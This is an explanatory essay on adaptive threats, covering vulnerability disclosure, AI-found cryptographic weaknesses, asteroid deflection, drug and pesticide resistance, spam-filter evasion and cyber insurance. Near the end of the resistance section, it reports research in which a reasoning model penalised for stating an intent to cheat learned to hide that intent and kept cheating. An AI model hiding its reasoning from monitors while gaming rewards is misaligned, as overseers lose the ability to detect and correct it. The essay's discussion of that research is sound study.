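Deception stops working when it is overused. Suppose 20 houses in a town have burglar alarms, each with a box on the wall, and burglars avoid any house with at least a 40% chance of an alarm. If 20 more households put up empty boxes, a house with a box has a 50% chance of an alarm, and burglars avoid all 40. If 60 households do so, the chance falls to 25%, and once burglars learn this, they ignore every box, including those on houses with alarms. Deception can also mislead the defender's own side. A government that exaggerates its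 defences to deter terrorists may convince its own officials that the defences need no more money.

Software companies pay rewards, called bug bounties, to outsiders who report flaws in their programs. The rewards give someone who finds a flaw a reason to report it instead of selling it to criminals.

### What a leak would cost

Secrets often leak, so defenders have to consider how much damage a leak would do. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in a day, but may need years to replace a cipher. Modern cryptographers usually publish their designs, because they trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

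The airport patrols in Los Angeles follow the same principle, since the police need to hide only the latest randomly drawn schedule, which they replace regularly. A broken camera is a much worse secret to depend on, because one employee can reveal it and the weakness remains until someone repairs the camera. The number of attackers in the design basis threat would also be hard to change if it leaked, since a plant would need time to hire guards and build barriers to stop a larger group.

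Secrecy also hides mistakes, but a government can get some of the benefit of outside criticism without publishing an assessment. The National Research Council's reviewers found the wrong formula in DHS's bioterrorism assessment even though the assessment was classified. A few reviewers will still miss errors that a larger readership might catch.

### Flaws in software

Someone who finds a flaw in a program often tells its maker first, and publishes only after the maker releases a fix or a deadline passes. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. The deadline, often 90 days, puts pressure on companies that would otherwise leave the flaw unfixed.

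Even a software fix gives attackers information, because they can compare the old code with the new. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* that fixing a previously unknown flaw caused a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Fixing a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared security flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks come earlier and reach more of the possible targets, but didn't change their total number. Earlier attacks are still more likely to succeed, because fewer users have installed the fix. If 10% of users have installed it, about 900 of 1,000 attacks will succeed, compared with about 200 if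 80% have.

Keeping a security flaw secret doesn't help if attackers already know about it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then rose by as much as 100,000 times. But the study covers only flaws that attackers had found, so it can't show how many others would have stayed secret. The timing of attacks is also poorly recorded. For nearly two-thirds of the 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, the earliest date they could find was when a catalogue listed the flaw, not when attacks began.

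AI has made software flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws, to search their own software and open-source code. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The American group's disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. The share of its flaws that attackers used within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%.

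This fall comes mostly from the larger number of disclosures. Attackers used about 6.5 of the flaws the group disclosed each month within three months of disclosure, both before and after the model arrived. So there is no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, but also no sign yet that they prevented attacks. Because the numbers are small, Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change. The group fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the result may not apply to flaws that companies publish without a fix.

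One helpful side effect was displacement. Outside researchers who had worked only on this group's code reported 57% fewer flaws there, but about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies.

Whether to keep an unfixed flaw secret depends largely on how soon attackers would find it anyway. Suppose a fix will take six months, and attackers who know about the flaw do $10 million of damage a month. If the finder publishes immediately, attackers start right away, but users can switch off the affected feature, which cuts the damage to $3 million a month, or $18 million over the six months. If the finder keeps quiet, attackers have some chance each month of discovering the flaw themselves.

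| Chance each month that attackers find the flaw | Expected damage if the finder keeps quiet | Damage if the finder publishes at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9.7 million | $18 million |
| 10% | $17.8 million | $18 million |
| 20% | $30.5 million | $18 million |

Better AI models make everyone more likely to find flaws that have been kept secret. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet disclosed. Secrecy will protect the undisclosed flaws for less time once attackers have similar models.

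### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods (Anthropic 2026). They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and does not share these weaknesses. Both now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

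Deciding whether to publish is harder here than in ordinary coordinated disclosure because no single company can release a fix. Everyone who uses the affected methods has to replace them, and a warning that persuades people to do so also alerts attackers to a weakness they could look for.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Publication also let outsiders check the work. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, though the AES result is harder to verify. Most outsiders can't check the December findings.

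In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer who co-founded an encryption company, supports careful disclosure of discoveries that threaten systems in use. She opposes slowing the research itself, because adversaries could make the same discoveries and because people come to trust ciphers that survive attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her article in their statement, so her disagreement is with people who want less research, not with the companies' decision to withhold their methods.

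If Goldwasser is right that others will make the same discoveries, the companies' secrecy gives everyone only a limited time to switch. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. If they had, a third laboratory could probably find them too.

Saying so little also left room for rumours. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes a rumour that AI companies were withholding such discoveries, which turned out to be true, and another that AI had "cracked" encryption, which was apparently false. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

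### Redacted reports on AI companies

AI companies also have to decide how much outsiders may publish about the companies' weaknesses. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators. The evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

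There are good reasons to remove some passages. A detailed account of how to get round a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to do so, at least until the company fixes the gap. But companies also have a motive to remove passages that are merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell why a line was blacked out. Evaluators can help by stating how much they had to leave out and whether it would change a reader's conclusions. GAO criticised the NRC for dropping two weapons from the design basis threat, and did so without naming the weapons.

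### The deflection dilemma

Publishing even a list of asteroids could help an adversary. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that anyone able to push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth could also push a harmless one onto such a course. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids around a kilometre wide whose orbits cross Earth's. Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into Earth. A proposed survey would find nearly all of the roughly 2,000 that they thought existed. With 20 times as many known, an attacker would have a suitable asteroid about every five years.

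They still thought the survey was reasonable, but they opposed building the means to deflect asteroids in advance. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at one in a few thousand. Having those means ready would do more harm than good if it created even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a dictator, a religious fanatic or a careless technician would cause such an impact. They saw little risk in waiting because the survey would probably give decades of warning. That argument is weaker for smaller asteroids such as 2024 YR4, which astronomers discovered only eight years before its possible impact.

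In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one. Stevenson reports in *Paradoxes of Planetary Defence* that the collision alone should have changed Dimorphos's orbital period by about seven minutes. The actual change was about 33 minutes, because debris flying off the asteroid gave it an extra push.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that asteroids would make poor weapons. They are slow, easy to see coming and usable only once, and the victims might be able to push them away. A group that wanted to kill indiscriminately could develop a biological weapon far more cheaply. It is also easier to make an asteroid miss Earth than to make it hit. The Dimorphos test supports this point because the push was nearly five times stronger than the collision alone would have produced. That extra push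 would be fine for a defender but could ruin an attacker's aim. However, an attacker could correct the course with further pushes, and Sagan and Ostro did not think that hitting Earth would be orders of magnitude harder than missing it.

These replies are most convincing when the adversary is a government with ordinary military aims. Founders Pledge concedes that armed forces sometimes develop weapons of doubtful use, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, and that asteroid attacks could become more likely if people settle other planets.

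An honest attempt to deflect an asteroid can also endanger people who were safe before, because a push that is too weak may make it hit a different country instead of missing Earth. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (2021) discusses this as the "Real Deflection Dilemma". Founders Pledge suggests that countries could share the exact path of any planned deflection. Others could then see who would be at risk if the push fell short, and use their own telescopes to check that the asteroid was moving as promised.

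## What about hazards that adapt without intending to?

Antibiotics change the bacteria that doctors use them against, through a process biologists call selection. The bacteria in an infection differ slightly from one another. A drug kills most of them, but a few survive because they happen to carry a protective mutation. Those few multiply into the space the others left, and their descendants inherit the mutation. Bacteria don't learn about our plans, so a government can publish its plans for antibiotics without giving them an advantage.

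The speed of selection is easy to calculate in simple cases. Suppose a resistant strain makes up 0.1% of a population, and a drug makes its odds (the number of resistant bacteria for each susceptible one) grow by 10% per generation. After *n* generations,

odds = (0.001 / 0.999) × 1.1ⁿ

The strain reaches half the population when the odds equal 1, which takes ln(999) / ln(1.1), or about 72 generations.

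| Generation | Share of the population that is resistant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 24 | 1% |
| 48 | 9% |
| 72 | 49% |
| 96 | 90% |

If a hospital first notices the strain at 1%, a third of the time has already passed. The 72 generations take a day and a half for bacteria that divide every half hour and 18 years for an insect with four generations a year.

The formula also lets us compare ways of slowing the strain. If the strain starts out ten times rarer, it reaches half the population only 24 generations later, while halving its advantage to 5% adds about 69 generations. Many resistance mutations are a handicap where there is no drug, so the odds shrink there.

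### Resistant infections

The World Health Organization (WHO) tracks antibiotic resistance using laboratory results from around the world. PAHO, its regional office for the Americas, summarises the latest surveillance report in *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025). In 2023 one in six laboratory-confirmed infections resisted antibiotics. The share was one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean, one in five in Africa and one in seven in the Americas. More than 40% of *E. coli* and 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, two common causes of bloodstream infections, now resist the drugs doctors normally try first. Wang (2025), in a Xinhua report with the same title, adds that resistance rose between 2018 and 2023 in over 40% of the bacterium-drug pairings WHO monitors.

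These figures rest on more than 23 million infections, according to Gavi's *Common bacterial infections becoming increasingly untreatable, WHO warns*, but the data have large gaps. Nearly half of all countries reported nothing for 2023, and about half of those that did report lacked the systems to produce reliable data. Doctors in poorer hospitals may also send a sample to the laboratory only after the first drug has failed, which would make resistance look more common than it is. WHO was still using the 2023 figure in November 2026, when it published *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing*. By then 173 countries had a plan for dealing with resistance, but only 22% of countries reported having both funded and fully carried out their plan.

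In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have lived if ordinary drugs had worked on their infections. They estimated that 4.71 million would have lived if they had had no infection instead of a resistant one. Using the first definition, they forecast 1.91 million deaths in 2050 and 39.1 million from 2025 to 2050, with a 95% range of 33 to 46 million. Shetty (2026), in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*, reports this as "up to 39 million deaths", but 39 million is the central estimate, not the upper limit.

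Researchers can forecast this adaptive threat 25 years ahead partly because most of the forecast increase in deaths comes from changes in the human population rather than in the bacteria. The death rate rises from 14.2 to 20.4 per 100,000, but after adjusting for the growing share of old people it falls to 12.4. The forecast therefore depends less on guessing the next mutation than one might expect. It could still be badly wrong if a strain that resists the last-resort drugs spread widely. An earlier and much-criticised British review projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050, about five times as many.

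Naghavi and colleagues also separated the causes of past changes in deaths. Between 1990 and 2019, the growing share of bacteria that resist drugs would by itself have added 675,000 deaths a year on the broader definition, while a lower death rate from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection, prevented 3.09 million. Vaccines and clean water probably account for much of that decline, especially among small children, whose deaths from resistant infections fell by more than half. Preventing an infection helps whichever drugs the bacteria resist, just as a backup pumping station helps whatever made the first one fail. It also avoids a course of antibiotics, which reduces selection for resistance.

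### Several drugs at once

Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs together because a microbe is unlikely to resist all of them. Take an infection of 10 billion bacteria in which one in 100 million resists drug A and, independently, one in 100 million resists drug B. About 100 bacteria will survive A alone, and they can regrow into an infection that A can't treat. Only one bacterium in 10 million billion resists both drugs, so the chance that this infection contains even one of them is about one in a million.

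Giving the same drugs one after the other loses this advantage. If the 100 bacteria that survive drug A regrow to 10 billion before the patient gets drug B, about 100 of the 10 billion will resist both drugs.

The calculation also fails if the two kinds of resistance don't arise independently. Bacteria can pass genes to one another, sometimes several resistance genes at once, so a single transfer can make a bacterium resistant to both drugs.

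Hospitals have tried varying drugs in a different way. Each patient still usually gets one main antibiotic, but the hospital changes which one. Under "cycling", doctors on a ward prefer one drug for several weeks and then switch to another. Under "mixing", they switch with each new patient. Mathematical models had suggested that variety would slow resistance, because no strain would have the same advantage for long.

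van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance*, tested this in eight European intensive care units. Each unit cycled three classes of antibiotic every six weeks for nine months and mixed them for another nine, in random order. Once a month, researchers took swabs from every patient present. Resistant bacteria turned up in 23% of patients during cycling and 22% during mixing. The trial had been designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it can't rule out a small one.

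*The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on acquisition of antibiotic resistant bacteria* (van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis, followed individual patients who had no resistant bacteria at first. Of these, 7.3% picked up resistant bacteria during cycling and 5.1% during mixing. This hints that mixing is better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and doctors took fewer samples during mixing, so they had fewer chances to find resistance. The results of an earlier study in a single unit, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, favored cycling, but that difference was also not significant once the researchers excluded an unrelated outbreak.

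Neither trial shows that varying drugs is useless, because van Duijn and colleagues could not make a fair comparison with a period of ordinary care. The results are less surprising than they look, because both schedules used about the same total amount of antibiotics, and under both a bacterium usually had to survive only one of the three drugs at a time.

### Leaving some insects alone

Since 1996, farmers have planted more than a billion hectares of crops engineered to make insect-killing proteins from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). To slow resistance, many of them also plant refuges, areas of ordinary crops where susceptible insects survive. *Governing evolution*, which compares Bt crops in four countries, explains the genetics behind this seemingly counterproductive practice of feeding the pest.

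An insect has two copies of each gene, and often both must be resistant for it to survive on a Bt crop. If one copy in 1,000 is resistant, about one insect in a million has two. Out of 100 million larvae in Bt fields, about 100 would survive. With no other moths nearby, they would mate with each other, and all their offspring would be resistant. If a nearby refuge supplies 10,000 susceptible moths, about 99% of the survivors' mates will come from the refuge. Offspring of those matings have only one resistant copy, so the Bt crop kills them.

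How well this works in practice varies a lot. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) examined 73 cases, each covering one pest, one country and one toxin. By 2020, resistance had made the crop less effective in 26 of them, up from 3 in 2005. Another 17 showed early warnings of resistance, and in the other 30 the insects were as susceptible as before. *Rootworm resistance to Bt associated with increased injury to corn pyramids* (Tabashnik and Carriere, 2025) puts the number of cases with reduced effectiveness at 31 or more.

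The pink bollworm, a cotton pest, fared differently in three countries that planted Bt cotton. According to *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (2019), farmers in the southwestern United States planted refuges of ordinary cotton for a decade, then eradicated the insect with the help of Bt cotton and mass releases of sterile moths. Indian farmers planted few refuges, and resistance became widespread, even to cotton with two toxins. Chinese farmers planted refuges unknowingly, because a quarter of the cheap second-generation hybrid seed they bought grew into ordinary cotton, and low levels of resistance declined. The three countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison suggests that refuges counter resistance but doesn't prove it.

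A study of another Chinese pest is stronger evidence because it has both a long record and a model. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports that a resistance mutation rose from 0.1% of gene copies in 2006 to 10% in 2016. A single copy of this mutation gives a lot of protection, which should make refuges much less effective. The odds of a gene copy carrying the mutation had grown by about 60% a year. At that rate the mutation would have reached roughly 42% of copies by 2020, but it stayed at 10%.

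Meanwhile, farmers had planted less cotton because labour was expensive and cotton prices were low. They grew more maize and other non-Bt crops that the bollworm eats. The effective refuge grew from an average of 66% of the bollworm's habitat in 2007–2015 to 85% in 2016–2019. Guan and colleagues simulated the insect's evolution using measured survival rates. In the simulation, the mutation passed 75% by 2007 without refuges, but reached only 13% in 2020 with the refuges that actually existed, close to the observed figure.

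This is better evidence than anyone has for a model of terrorists, but it only explains what has already happened. Before 2016, researchers wrongly expected resistance to rise quickly because they had not foreseen what the farmers would do. The larger refuge also led to more bollworm damage to the other crops.

### Farmers who don't plant refuges

A farmer who plants a refuge loses part of a harvest, while everyone nearby benefits. An analysis of 12 years of field trials in ten American states, described by Iowa State University, found that western corn rootworms increasingly survive on Bt maize. Beckwith's *Consequences of overplanting rootworm-resistant maize in the US Corn Belt* reports the study's estimate that planting too much Bt maize cost farmers $1.6 billion. David Hennessy, one of the researchers, says that each farmer ignores the harm that increasing resistance does to others.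 He adds, in Purdue University's *Midwestern field trials suggest overuse of rootworm-resistant corn reduces farmers’ profits* (2025), that many farmers plant more than is good even for themselves. Better information might therefore help without new rules.

Compliance appears to be higher in Spain. In *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report*, the European Union's food safety authority records that 97% of 250 growers said they had complied with refuge rules. That figure includes 46 growers whose fields were too small for the rules to apply. Of the other 204, 196 said they had planted a refuge.

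Even growers who comply may not stop the rootworm. University of Arizona's *Returning to Farming's Roots in the Battle Against the 'Billion-Dollar Beetle'* says that refuges alone have not been enough. Seed companies have responded by adding further defences to the same plant, for the same reason that doctors combine drugs. *Governing evolution* notes that crops with two toxins delay resistance better than crops with one. But the defences have to be combined before resistance to one of them spreads. Tabashnik and Carriere link rootworms' resistance to Bt with more damage to maize that pairs Bt with a newer defence. Once most of the insects can survive the first defence, the plant relies almost entirely on the second.

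### Spam

Spammers intend to get past filters, but they don't have to understand how filters work. A spammer can send 100 versions of an advertisement to test accounts, see that three arrive, and send those three to ten million people. Other spammers copy whatever reaches their own inboxes. The wording of spam then evolves much as bacteria do, except that people copy it.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) presented the first formal model of a filter facing an opponent. An ordinary spam filter scores each word and blocks any message whose total is too high. In the model, the spammer looks for the changes that get a message below the limit with the least loss of sales, since an advertisement that can't name its product sells less of it. The improved filter also blocks innocent-looking messages that could be spam disguised with little loss of sales. In tests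 with simulated spammers, it did much better than the ordinary filter.

But the spammer in this model responds to the ordinary filter, and a real spammer would then respond to the improved one. The model also assumes that each side knows a great deal about the other, which is the same assumption that supporters of adversarial risk analysis object to in game theory.

Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped part of that assumption in 2005. In *Adversarial Learning*, they asked how much a spammer could learn about an unknown filter by sending it test messages. They proved that if the filter adds up word scores and every change to a message counts equally, the spammer can find a way past it that uses at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests needed grows slowly enough to be practical.

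Their *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, from the same year, examined the cruder method of padding spam with words that are common in honest email. If a message scores 6, the limit is 2 and each added word lowers the score by 0.2, then 20 words are enough. A spammer with no feedback could get half of the blocked messages past two real types of filter by adding 150 words or fewer. A spammer who could send test messages needed only 30, so quick feedback helps spammers as it does card thieves.

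Filters have nevertheless held up well. Google said in 2023 that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. If those figures are right, up to about 15 million a day still get through. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from and to keep complaints low. A spammer can reword a message almost for free, but needs time and money to build a good reputation for a new domain. Adaptation slows when each new variant takes more time and money to produce, whether the variants are designed or arise by trial and error.

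### What selection can't do

Selection means that defences can change the hazard, contrary to one of the assumptions behind a flood calculation, but studying the hazard still leaves it unchanged. A health ministry therefore gains nothing from secrecy, but it also can't deter bacteria or bluff them as an empty alarm box might bluff a burglar.

Selection also favors only what helps now, so a resistance mutation that is currently a handicap becomes rarer even if it would be useful later. A terrorist group can hold back its best method until the defender has come to rely on the wrong barrier, but bacteria can't save up their resistance until a hospital has run out of other drugs. Refuges rely on this lack of foresight, because resistant moths mate with the susceptible moths that come out of the refuge even though this slows the spread of resistance.

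Because of these limits, researchers can often model how selection will proceed and slow it down. They can measure how fast a variant is spreading, what handicap it carries and how much of the population the defence reaches. An analyst has no equivalent measurements for a terrorist's aims. Researchers find it harder to predict which new mutation will appear and what doctors and farmers will do.

Selection can defeat a defence even when nobody is trying to defeat it. Training an AI system reinforces whatever scores well, so developers who use a detector to penalise bad behaviour may reinforce bad behaviour that the detector misses. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, found that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often kept cheating.

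## Can insurers price the risk of cyberattack?

Hackers adapt too, and insurers risk money every year on forecasts of what they will do. In return for a premium, a cyber insurer pays a company's costs after an attack, such as restoring its computers and compensating customers whose data the attackers stole. If an insurer forecasts badly, the error usually shows up in its accounts within a few years, a kind of test that no government assessment of terrorism has faced.

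Insurers start from frequency (how often a loss occurs) and severity (how much it costs). Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. It expects 100 losses costing $10 million, or $1,000 per policy. If the losses are independent, the total varies by about 10% from year to year, because the standard deviation of the number of losses is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. If the insurer charges $2,000 per policy, it collects $20 million and will hardly ever pay out more than $13 million.

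Insurers can price the risk of cyberattack from past claims only if those claims are a good guide to next year's and the losses are mostly independent. For example, an insurer that collects $20 million a year in premiums would owe ten years' premiums in a single year if one flaw in widely used software caused $200 million in claims on a fifth of its policies.

Even a slight tendency for clients to suffer losses together takes away most of the benefit of selling more policies. Statisticians measure this tendency as a correlation, from 0 for independent losses to 1 for losses that always occur together.

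| Number of policies | Typical yearly variation, independent losses | Typical yearly variation, correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 140% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 100% |

A hurricane damages many insured houses at once, but only in one region, so an insurer can use premiums from Japan to cover losses in Florida. Companies in both places run the same software, so a single cyberattack can cause losses in both. Attackers also have a reason to look for flaws in popular programs, because each one gives them many victims for little extra work. In 2023 a gang called Clop used a single flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations.

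### Ransomware

Early cyber insurance mostly covered stolen personal data. By 2019 gangs were making far more money from ransomware, which locks a company's files until it pays. Insurers could learn little from old claims about how often these attacks would happen or how much they would cost. American cyber insurers' loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, rose from about 45% in 2019 to roughly two-thirds in 2020 and 2021. Insurers also have to pay staff and brokers, so some insurers lost money.

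Insurance can also influence the attackers. The gang behind the HardBit ransomware asked victims how much cover they had, so it could set its demand to match.

Insurers responded by raising prices and demanding better security, such as multifactor authentication and backups that attackers can't reach. American clients of the broker Marsh paid about 130% more in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. The loss ratio fell back to around 45% in 2022, but this doesn't prove that the security requirements worked. Doubling premiums would cut a loss ratio of 66% to 33% even if claims stayed the same. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also disrupted several gangs that year, which may have reduced claims.

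### NotPetya and the war exclusion

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive software in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The software, later named NotPetya, copied itself from computer to computer and soon reached multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid did not get their files back. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

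Some victims claimed on ordinary property policies, which insurers had priced without a worldwide computer attack in mind. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion and the food company Mondelez more than $100 million. Their insurers refused to pay, citing clauses that excluded hostile or warlike acts. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and in 2023 an appeals court agreed that the exclusion required some kind of military action. Mondelez settled its case in 2022, and Merck settled in 2024 before the state's supreme court could decide.

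Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks, including those that seriously impair a country's ability to function, from cyber policies starting or renewing from the end of March 2023. Insurers no longer have to estimate how likely those attacks are, but their clients now bear the loss. After an attack, someone must also establish which government was behind it, and governments rarely admit responsibility.

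### Models and scans

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk) is a method that companies use to estimate their own cyber risk. An analyst estimates how often attackers will target the company, then compares their skill with the strength of its defences to estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds. The analyst also adds up the costs of a successful attack, both immediate ones and later ones such as lawsuits. Each input is a range, and a computer draws thousands of combinations to produce a spread of possible losses. With 20 serious attempts a year, a 5% chance of success and an average cost of $300,000 per successful attack, the expected loss is $300,000 a year.

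This breaks the familiar product of threat, vulnerability and consequence into smaller factors. Unless the analyst revises the figure of 20 attempts when the defences change, the result has the same fault as the bioterrorism tree. The method is also more widely known than used. Istari's *Cyber risk quantified cyber risk managed* summarises a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 17% of companies quantified their cyber risk and a tiny minority used FAIR.

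Insurers worry more about many clients claiming at once, and buy catastrophe models to estimate that risk. The modelling firms list many possible events, such as a three-day failure of a large cloud provider, and estimate the claims from data on which companies depend on that provider. An insurer can check much of this data by asking its clients what they use. The estimated frequency of each event is much closer to a guess, because most of the events have never happened. Investors seem unconvinced by the models. *Cyber-Insurance Growth Brings Rising Underwriting Risks* (2026) reports that cyber makes up only about 1.4% of a $63 billion market in securities that pass insurers' risks to investors, and links this small share to the difficulty of modelling cyber risk.

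Insurers also scan clients' computers from the internet, looking for outdated software and exposed login pages. In the best-known test of this approach, in 2015, Yang Liu and colleagues used 258 outside measurements of organisations' networks to predict which would report a breach. Their method flagged 90% of the organisations that reported one and 10% of those that didn't.

If 1% of 10,000 companies will have a breach, a scan that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would flag 90 companies that will be breached and 990 that won't. A flagged company would have an 8.3% chance of a breach, compared with about 0.1% for an unflagged one. The scan would therefore be very useful for setting prices, though it couldn't reliably tell a particular company that it is about to be hacked. However, attackers can run the same scans, and they change which weaknesses they look for, so an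 insurer has to keep retesting how well scan results predict claims.

That link can also mislead. Coalition, an insurer that scans its clients' systems, reported that clients with a certain Cisco device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. The device may have let attackers in, or the companies that owned one may have been larger and more attractive targets. Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed research on measuring cyber risk and warned about inferring causes from such correlations. Simple statistics can even make better security appear to cause more breaches, because a bank, for instance, spends far more on security than a bakery and also attracts far more hackers.

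Woods and Böhme also found in their review that researchers disagree about whether data breaches are becoming more frequent, and that cyber losses are not exceptional in either their typical or extreme size. An insurer can therefore use methods from other business risks to estimate the size of a loss, but it still has to work out how many clients might suffer losses at the same time.

Better data would help insurers estimate how often attacks occur, but companies have been reluctant to share records of attacks and losses. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues propose using cryptography to calculate totals for a group of companies without revealing any one company's figures.

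### Why insurers still make money

Most cyber policies last a year, so insurers can revise their forecasts much sooner than a government that builds a barrier, which may have to rely on its forecast for 30 years. In the invented example, the insurer collected $20 million and expected to pay $10 million. If attackers find a method that raises claims by half, it pays $15 million, probably still covers most of its costs, and charges more the next year. It can also refuse clients with poor security, cap each payment and exclude events it can't afford. It only has to forecast total claims, not which clients the attackers will choose.

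The results so far support this argument. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that cyber insurance has remained profitable and that worldwide premiums passed $16 billion in 2025. But these profits come from years without a catastrophe on the scale insurers fear most, and an insurer that charged nothing to cover a once-in-50-years disaster would also look profitable in most years.

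Insurers can reprice every year, but competition may stop them from raising prices. According to the rating agency AM Best, the American cyber insurance loss ratio reached 53% in 2025, passing 50% for the first time since the ransomware surge. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that prices fell again in early 2026, for the eighth quarter in a row. Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had pushed prices up immediately, but that prices are now falling faster as losses rise.

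Claims by third parties, such as customers who sue after a breach, are also increasing by about 30%. These claims take longer to settle, so the 2025 policies may be less profitable than they look now.

Rating agencies disagree about how fast the American cyber insurance market is growing. AM Best counted premiums of $7.5 billion in 2025, up from $7.1 billion, but Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) reports that most of the increase came from one insurer moving existing business into the country. Fitch reported growth of nearly 11% and attributed it to a surge in the number of policies, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026).

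### What AI changes

AI could make last year's claims a worse guide to next year's. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) describes research by the rating agency Moody's, which found that AI had so far strengthened known methods such as phishing instead of creating new ones. But attackers can now search networks for weaknesses faster than defenders can fix them, and attacks that used to take weeks can take hours. Fitch also expects attacks to become more frequent. Coalition has warned that AI could raise both claims and premiums (Underhill, 2026, *Coalition*).

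These are forecasts by companies that sell insurance or rate insurers, and AI's share of losses is hard to identify in claims data. The insurer Allianz ranks AI as the second-biggest worry among businesses, yet AI is not among the top 20 causes in its claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports the company's explanation that staff file most AI losses under other headings, such as cyber or product liability. This is plausible, but it means that insurers are not yet collecting the records they would need to set a price.

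AI can also cause losses without any attacker, for example when a company's chatbot gives harmful advice. The modelling firm CyberCube drew a grid of six types of AI event against 11 types of policy, and left each insurer to mark the 66 squares as covered, excluded or unclear (Hinton (2026), in *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map*).

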